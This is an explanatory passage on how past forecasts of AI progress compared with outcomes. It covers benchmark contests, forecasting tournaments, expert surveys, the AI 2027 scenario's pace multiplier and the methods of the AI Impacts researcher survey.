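On 17 July 2022, just after the first results, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for MATH and MMLU in June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the outcomes. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The best MMLU score, 86.4% by OpenAI's GPT-4, was at his 66th percentile. The pooled Metaculus forecast from the same day was similar but slightly higher, and he judged it slightly better than his own.

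The Hypermind forecasters could change their forecasts until 14 August, so they had an extra month of information and could have read Steinhardt's forecasts. They did well on MATH, with a narrower range that contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned in July that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low. He had estimated that simply combining two existing language models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would score 74.2%. The forecasters could have noticed at the time that their median was below what existing systems could probably achieve together.

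Two good forecasts don't prove much, and Steinhardt himself notes that he has a sample of two. A calibrated forecaster will have both results land between the 25th and 75th percentiles only one time in four, while someone whose distributions are far too wide will see this much more often. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd also knew about Minerva, which had just raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%, so they forecast the year after a jump well, which is easier than forecasting the jump itself.

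He had written down his reasons in advance, so he could also check those to help distinguish a sound forecast from a lucky one. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and considered a gain of 14 percentage points easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more data. For MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the progress to come from larger general-purpose models.

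The rules also affected his percentile on MATH, because the question barred systems from using a calculator and from training on certain data. One method in the paper that set the 69.6% record would have added about ten points, but it relied on the excluded data. With those points, the result would probably have been above his median instead of below it. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. When a reader asked why that shouldn't count, one of the benchmark's creators replied that many competition problems become trivial once a program can try a thousand possible answers, so the score would no longer measure problem-solving.

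Another reader, who had entered both this contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Readers then argued about whether people with inside knowledge should bet on such questions. If they don't, a contest measures the surprise of outsiders, and a result can surprise every entrant even though dozens of people at one company already know it.

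### Progress outside the benchmarks

The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed had started earlier and covered much more than test scores. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, with prize money, and forecasters predicted outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. The questions were about benchmarks, computing power (such as how much a graphics chip can do per dollar), the number of new papers in various research fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

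In Prieto's pooled test of the 69 resolved questions, underestimates on benchmarks offset overestimates of computing power and papers. Forecasters were also slightly too optimistic about the economic indicators, but that error could have been due to chance. Benchmarks differed greatly from each of the other groups, and in Prieto's regression a gap that large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time.

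Prieto gave reasons not to conclude from these forecasts that AI systems are improving quickly on tests while the world outside barely changes. Several of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips that AI developers rely on. Forecasters who expected the TOP500's computing power to grow faster than it did may still have been right about AI. The paper counts have a similar weakness, because over six months the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

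He also noted that most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after. His evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is therefore stronger than his evidence of overestimates. The overestimates are real errors on the questions as written, but they are weak evidence about whether people expected too much of AI's effect on the world. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus had found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Two years later, the benchmark questions alone would have suggested the opposite.

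The tournament's average log score was also low, at 0.701 against 2.17 for the whole site. Accuracy didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question, and it didn't get worse when the outcome was further in the future.

Forecasts were better on a smaller set of AI questions that Metaculus had run in late 2019 and early 2020. Their average log score on numerical questions was 1.766, which corresponds to putting almost six times as much probability density on the outcome as a flat forecast would, compared with about twice as much for the larger set. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists. But only 11 of the numerical questions had resolved, so either the people or the questions could explain the difference.

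Prieto looked for a common cause behind the ten biggest misses and didn't find one. They included questions about computing, the economy, and text and image benchmarks. None resembled the Minerva case, where one paper appeared just before a deadline and overturned the forecast.

### Superforecasters and specialists

Neither contest offers much evidence about who forecasts AI best, because neither compared separate groups on the same questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, mostly in the risks the tournament covered: AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast and debated in four stages between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments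 that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The forecasts were final on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Four concerned results that AI systems achieved. Besides MATH and MMLU, they covered QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the outcomes were:

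| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Comparing the averages with 100% makes them look worse than they are. The natural way to turn a forecast of a score into a single probability is to take the chance that the group gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. For the Olympiad, it is the chance of a gold medal at least as early as the actual one. If the averages were calculated this way, even perfectly calibrated forecasters would average 50%, because the outcome would land in the upper half of their distribution as often as in the lower half. The specialists' 43.5% for QuALITY would then be close to what a good forecaster should expect, and their other three figures would be too low.

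If the four questions were unrelated, a calibrated group would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand. The specialists could therefore have been unlucky, but the superforecasters almost certainly expected too little progress. The real odds are less extreme for both groups because the same advances in language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks.

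Steinhardt had reached a similar ranking two years before the questions resolved. The tournament asked about scores in 2024 and 2030, so in August 2023 he used the current Metaculus forecast for 2024 in place of the actual scores. It implied a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the specialists'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If a group had been calibrated, and the Metaculus forecasters had known no more than it did, its figures would have been about 5%.

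He traced part of the superforecasters' error to not knowing about Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Many had apparently not heard of it, perhaps because the first forecasts were due at about the time the paper came out, but the specialists had. In the later stage the superforecasters raised their estimates. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

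The tournament is not an independent repeat of Steinhardt's contest, because its participants could read his results and two of its four AI outcomes use the same benchmarks.

The tournament asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the Olympiad. In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* calls the test a computerised approximation of the exam and the medals unofficial, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts the result as gold-level performance. A forecaster who had an official medal in mind could reasonably have given this harder event a lower probability. That might explain some of the gap between the forecasts and the result, but hardly all of it. After Minerva, Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for an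 Olympiad gold from about ten years away to about seven, and the July 2025 results came after three.

The debates between participants didn't always help. The tournament asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost, and both the specialists and the superforecasters ended up predicting only $100 million to $180 million for 2030. In August 2023, Cotra wrote that she expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on her essay, pointed out that the specialists had begun with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussion. This moved them towards the group that was doing worse on AI. One argument for low numbers was that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

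### Hydrogen, carbon capture and two simple rules

Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, and their forecasts were more accurate each time. The climate questions in the same tournament suggest a possible explanation other than expertise.

In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' had been $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists were again more optimistic, and this time their optimism made them less accurate. They were different people from the AI specialists, so people who work on a technology might tend to expect it to advance quickly. With only two technologies to compare, the tournament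 can't show whether the AI specialists were more accurate because of this tendency or because of real insight into AI.

In the same tournament, with the same rules and rewards, forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Raising all their technology forecasts would have made the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts worse.

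Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

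Participants with the same overall accuracy could still differ greatly in their accuracy on AI. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Almost everyone gave these events a low probability and scored well on them, so a participant could be badly wrong about language models and still have a respectable average. The overall score is a poor guide to who understood AI, and the four AI outcomes are too few to use instead.

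The same feature of the questions helped two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat either rule. The institute says this was because the unlikely events didn't happen and many of the other quantities changed slowly along existing trends.

Neither rule would be a safe guide to AI progress. Applying the no-change rule to MATH in October 2022 would have meant forecasting that the best score would stay at 50%, but it rose to nearly 70% within eight months. Across all 38 questions, though, the no-change rule was more accurate than most participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was far more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the extended trend.

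The institute had also hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risks to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so the people who were least surprised by 2025 did not share a particular view of those risks. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the specialists gave it 9%.

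## Forecasts made since late 2024 and what happened

In late 2024, people who followed AI were arguing about whether progress would soon stall. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey on what AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it. A year later, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score the answers.

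Most respondents came to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Few groups expected faster progress, so an underestimate from these respondents is stronger evidence of collective surprise than the same underestimate from the general public.

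### Five benchmarks at the end of 2025

AI Digest chose benchmarks relevant to whether AI systems could take over AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs and feature requests from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. OSWorld tests everyday computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

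| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast. Even if the questions were unrelated, a calibrated group would see four or more results above its median about one time in five, so the direction of the errors proves little. The errors were much smaller than the 2022 error on MATH. The largest was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

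Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and found two likely reasons for the Cybench miss. Some people had reasoned that the tasks were hard, without extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability.

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) contains a third reason. The organisers had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A respondent who expected a gain of 27 points would have forecast 62% from the starting point given and 72% from the correct one, which would have halved the error.

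The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the only one that was too high, also has a problem with its starting point. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported a score of 71.7% for its new model, o3. That score was for the best of five attempts, but AI Digest counted only single attempts, for which the record that month was 62%. Some respondents forecast about 90%, arguing that scores tend to rise quickly to the top once they pass 70%. Epoch AI still found the overshoot slightly puzzling, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own tests.

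The median FrontierMath forecast in AI Digest's survey was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 24% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. People who answered before that announcement had a median about 30 points below the final result, so o3 had passed their forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its median would have been one of the largest underestimates in this field.

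Other forecasters overshot too. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the pooled forecast of 15 people in early 2025 had a median of 65.7% and gave only a 25% chance of a score below 52%. The Epoch AI staff member who wrote up the survey had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%, and later attributed his error to reading too much into o3. Part of the jump also came from a difference in who ran the test. The 24% came from OpenAI, while Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the question, never measured more than 18.7% for the same model.

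Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld result of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after the forecasts were scored, which raised the error from about 6 points to about 13. The benchmark's developers had also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web, so the test the respondents had in mind may have differed somewhat from the one the models took.

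Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 did so on each question. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The 684 intervals were tested against only five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than 684 independent forecasts would be.

### Revenue, danger ratings and public worry

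The survey's largest error was on revenue. AI Digest asked for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

An outdated baseline explains some of this. The survey materials gave a total of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but a better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

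The same people overestimated how much public opinion would change. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the share who mention computers or advancing technology had been below 0.5%. The median forecast was that this share would reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 0.6%.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to a higher rating for the ability to act autonomously, and both happened. They gave 30% to a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI scored that question as a yes, which gives a surprisal of 1.7 bits. But in mid-2025, AI Digest had expected to leave it unresolved, because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system in April. OpenAI also dropped its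 rating for persuasion, which voided a fourth question. A company that defines the ratings for its own models can remove a forecast surprise by changing those ratings.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So the 2025 benchmark results did little to settle which group was right about the longer term.

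### The expert panel's first tests

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a wider membership and looks further ahead. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers also survey 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers they reweight to match the US population.

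For many quantities, each panellist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues used these to calculate that about half (49%) of the spread in the experts' forecasts came from individual experts being unsure, and the other half from experts disagreeing with one another. The forecasts discussed below are mostly those of the median expert, but a sizeable minority always expected much more or much less.

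On FrontierMath, the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by the end of 2030, and the public's median was 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or higher, the level that the organisers treated as solving the benchmark. In his October 2026 comparison, Todd put the best score at 40% at the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%, and at 94% in September 2026. AI systems had passed the median expert's 2030 forecast more than four years early. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most members' forecasts. The best score passed his 2026 figure within months of his forecast.

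The panel's forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, failed even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

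That result comes from a set of only 15 problems, so a score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When the question opened, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2's five was a real improvement, but two or three extra problems on such a small test are a less dramatic advance than the change in percentages makes it look. The benchmark's makers also replace the problems regularly, so a later set could be harder. Todd gives 53% as the best score by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. His figure differs from the institute's, but even the lower one equals the median expert's forecast for 2030.

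METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a set level, such as 80%. This length is the model's time horizon. When the panel's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest one by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

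Todd says most forecasters expected three hours by December and were overtaken in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are slightly more favourable to the panel, because Mythos had passed the public's median but was still 18 to 24 minutes below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The forecasters had expected the record to slightly more than double in eight months, and it doubled in 18 days. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few late respondents may have known the result. Todd's own forecast for the end of the year was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

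One apparent miss looks smaller once the baseline is corrected. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. But the organisers had shown panellists a baseline of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later raised to about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the share of work AI assisted with rose by about 40% in roughly a year, while panellists had expected it to double. They would then have underestimated the level but overestimated the growth.

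Scoring the panel's forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates, as it does with yes-or-no questions that can resolve early only as yes. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so the institute could announce within weeks that its 2026 question about LiveCodeBench Pro would resolve at 33% or more. But the median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. If that forecast is far too high, the error won't count against the panel for years.

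The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify its most accurate forecasters as questions resolve, but many of the forecasts run to 2030 or 2040. The ninth round, held in May and June 2026 and described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about large-scale harm from AI by 2050. For now, readers can judge the panel only by a few fast-moving benchmarks and revenue figures.

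### Which groups came closest

Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over 18 months, and AI experts somewhat less. He thought only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin.

The ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave much lower probabilities to all four AI outcomes. It fits LEAP less well, because Murphy and colleagues found the two groups largely in agreement, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress overall. In the first three rounds, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the questions about AI progress. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on time horizons. The median superforecaster predicted that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030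 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

Superforecasters underestimated revenue. They thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, as his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year. Of his five formal forecasts on the panel, he counts three as within his interval and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too low. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

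The public expected less than the experts did on FrontierMath, work and companionship. But when the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, the public gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher probability (26%) than the experts did (23%). Superforecasters gave it 14%.

Murphy and colleagues used those scenario figures to contrast the experts with company leaders, several of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. At first they presented the 23% as the chance that progress would be rapid. But panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, expecting that share of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed this out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger called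 titotal wrote a full account of the error, and the institute revised its text. The experts probably do expect slower progress than the leaders, since their benchmark forecasts were low, but the 23% doesn't measure how much slower.

Scoring the leaders is even harder, because most of their statements gave no probabilities and the dates they predicted varied widely. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems that were better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, or AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities, might be five to ten years away. If Musk and Hassabis are scored as one group, their forecasts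 span a decade, and whether the group was slightly too fast depends on whose date the scorer picks.

Todd's rule of thumb is that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders expected within six months would take between six and 18 months.

### Scoring by pace

Some forecasts describe a path, with a value for each month or quarter, and contain no probabilities at all. Surprisal can't score them, so Lifland and Kokotajlo used a pace multiplier to grade *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027:

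m = actual progress ÷ predicted progress over the same period

A multiplier of 1 means AI is moving at the predicted speed, 2 means twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the multiplier is 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19.

The calculation is sensitive to the starting value. The 72% matches o3's best-of-five score, but AI Digest put the best single-attempt score at 70% in the spring of 2025. Starting from 70%, the multiplier would be 4.5 ÷ 15, or 0.3. Progress was slow either way, but the multiplier is about 1.5 times as high from 70% as from 72%.

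For some quantities, it is more natural to compare how long they took to reach a given level. The scenario had the leading AI company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which gives a multiplier of about 0.33 (two divided by six).

A scorer also has to choose a scale. The AI Digest respondents expected the three companies' revenue to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, and it rose to $30.4 billion. In dollars, the multiplier is 25.7 ÷ 11.3, or 2.3. But revenue tends to grow by a percentage each year, so doublings are a better unit. The respondents expected 1.8 doublings and there were 2.7, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. Benchmarks require the same choice. Todd came to think that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

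On the plain percentage scale, the multipliers for the AI Digest survey are 1.74 for Cybench, 1.35 for OSWorld, 1.06 for RE-Bench, 1.02 for FrontierMath and 0.78 for SWE-bench Verified. They average about 1.2, so progress on these benchmarks was about a fifth faster than the median respondent expected.

AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast overall as the scenario described. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 but few people would use them, which is roughly what happened.

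Their 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and it ranges from 58% to 66% depending on the exact method. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these higher figures a worse guide. The two methods diverge when some categories contain many more predictions than others. Suppose a scenario has eight predictions about computing power, all exactly on pace, and two about software, both at 0.3. The average over the ten predictions is 0.86, and the average over the two categories is 0.65. Both averages are valid, but the first gives most weight to the category with the most predictions, and the second weights the categories equally.

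The result for the time-horizon prediction depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model that the group had used in April 2025, which was the forecast it had meant to give. The curve that the group actually published on its graph contained an error and was too fast by about half, so the time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

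The writers had also predicted how much AI would speed up programmers at AI companies. Progress in this category was behind the predicted pace mainly because they later lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was only about as high as their original estimate for early 2025.

The scenario described a rapid advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months of progress would take about 32, which moves the start of the advance to December 2027. The same calculation moves its end from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later on, so their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

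Later data raised the multiplier. A preliminary update in July 2026 put it at about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. The multiplier is an average over the whole period since publication, so it can rise only slightly even when the recent pace has changed a lot. If the pace averaged 65% over the first nine months and 75% over the first 15, it would have been about 90% in the last six. This figure is rough because it assumes that the scenario's progress was spread evenly over the months and that the July update covered the same kinds of prediction as the earlier analysis.

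Revenue exceeded the scenario's predictions throughout. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with the $18 billion predicted. Todd notes that the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

A multiplier below 1 doesn't mean that Lifland and Kokotajlo were surprised by that amount. As Todd explains, *AI 2027* followed the course of events that its writers considered most likely, and their median dates were later. Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the most likely date. For example, Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AI that could take over an AI company's coding had a median of January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of a date after October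 2070.

Calibrated forecasters who publish their most likely path should therefore expect progress to be slower than that path more than half the time. Measuring how surprising a pace of 65% was would require the probability that the writers had given to progress that slow or slower, which a scenario doesn't include.

### The loudest predictions

Websites that grade public predictions give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists what its compilers consider the loudest public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026, it had graded five of its 11 entries, and only one of the five had come true.

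In all four misses, the forecaster expected AI to do something sooner than it did. Musk predicted that AI would surpass any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei predicted that it would be writing 90% of code by then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The oldest forecast dates from 2016, when the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site's compilers marked it as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024. That figure tests his advice about training, not his claim about performance.

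The site's success rate of one in five depends partly on which predictions it collects. Bold predictions attract attention, and in AI they usually promise a lot, soon. They also have the shortest deadlines, so they settle first. The six unsettled entries include AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away and Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years. If those two turn out to be right, the success rate will rise, but long after most readers have absorbed the current figure.

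The list also omits cautious forecasts that failed. Its only correct forecast is a bet by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, against the researcher Paul Christiano, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters who gave the same event a 2.3% chance were far more wrong than most people on the list, but low probabilities in a tournament don't make headlines. The median expert's 33% forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro didn't make headlines either.

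Marking predictions as hits and misses also loses information about how confident people were. Yudkowsky could take the bet without believing a gold medal was likely, as long as he thought it more likely than Christiano did. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who gave five predictions a 20% chance each would get one right on average.

The choice of events to forecast can raise or lower the share of forecasts that come true. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, publishes about ten predictions for the following 12 months. According to its *Predictions* (2026), 31 of the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions came true and eight more did so partly. Of the ten from 2025, two came true, five did so partly and three failed. Its writers choose events they consider individually unlikely, such as a particular takeover collapsing or a company passing a particular sum within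 a year, and they point out that they could score much better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

A success rate of 53% would be impressive for such events. It is also more than twice the rate on AI Forecast Ledger, which covers the same field and much of the same period. The two lists cannot be properly compared, though, because neither gives a reasonable probability for each prediction as of the day it was made.

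## AI researchers' forecasts of milestone dates

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed AI researchers to ask when machines would be able to fold laundry, write a school essay, prove new theorems and do every human job. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. The survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, is the longest-running of its kind. It shows what specialists expected years before ChatGPT and how much the forecasts had changed in later surveys.

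### How the survey works

Grace surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML and got 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 she added four more venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and got 2,778 replies. The 2024 survey got 1,580 replies, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023.

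To reduce selection bias, the AI Impacts team pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", according to its *FAQ*. Some bias remains, as researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents from this group expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

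Respondents get a random selection of the questions. In 2023 they were each asked about four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. In the survey, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not any lab would want to.

AI Impacts words its date questions in two ways. Half of respondents get the fixed-probability wording, and say in how many years the chance will be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-year wording, and say how likely the task is to be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. The two halves give different forecasts, although someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast under either wording. In 2023, the median respondent with the fixed-probability wording gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task within 20 years, while the median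 respondent with the fixed-year wording gave them a 30% chance. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces better forecasts, so they give the two equal weight.

### From three answers to one curve

Three points are not yet a forecast distribution. To get one, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. If the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve F is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

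Σ (pⱼ − F(tⱼ))²

They then average the N individual curves, year by year:

F̄(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the mean or median of the dates that people gave. Averaging those dates would not give a useful forecast, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean estimate of the time until machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was 784,000 years.

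Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rebuilt the 2023 calculation to see how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that matched every answer exactly, however, hardly changed the combined result.

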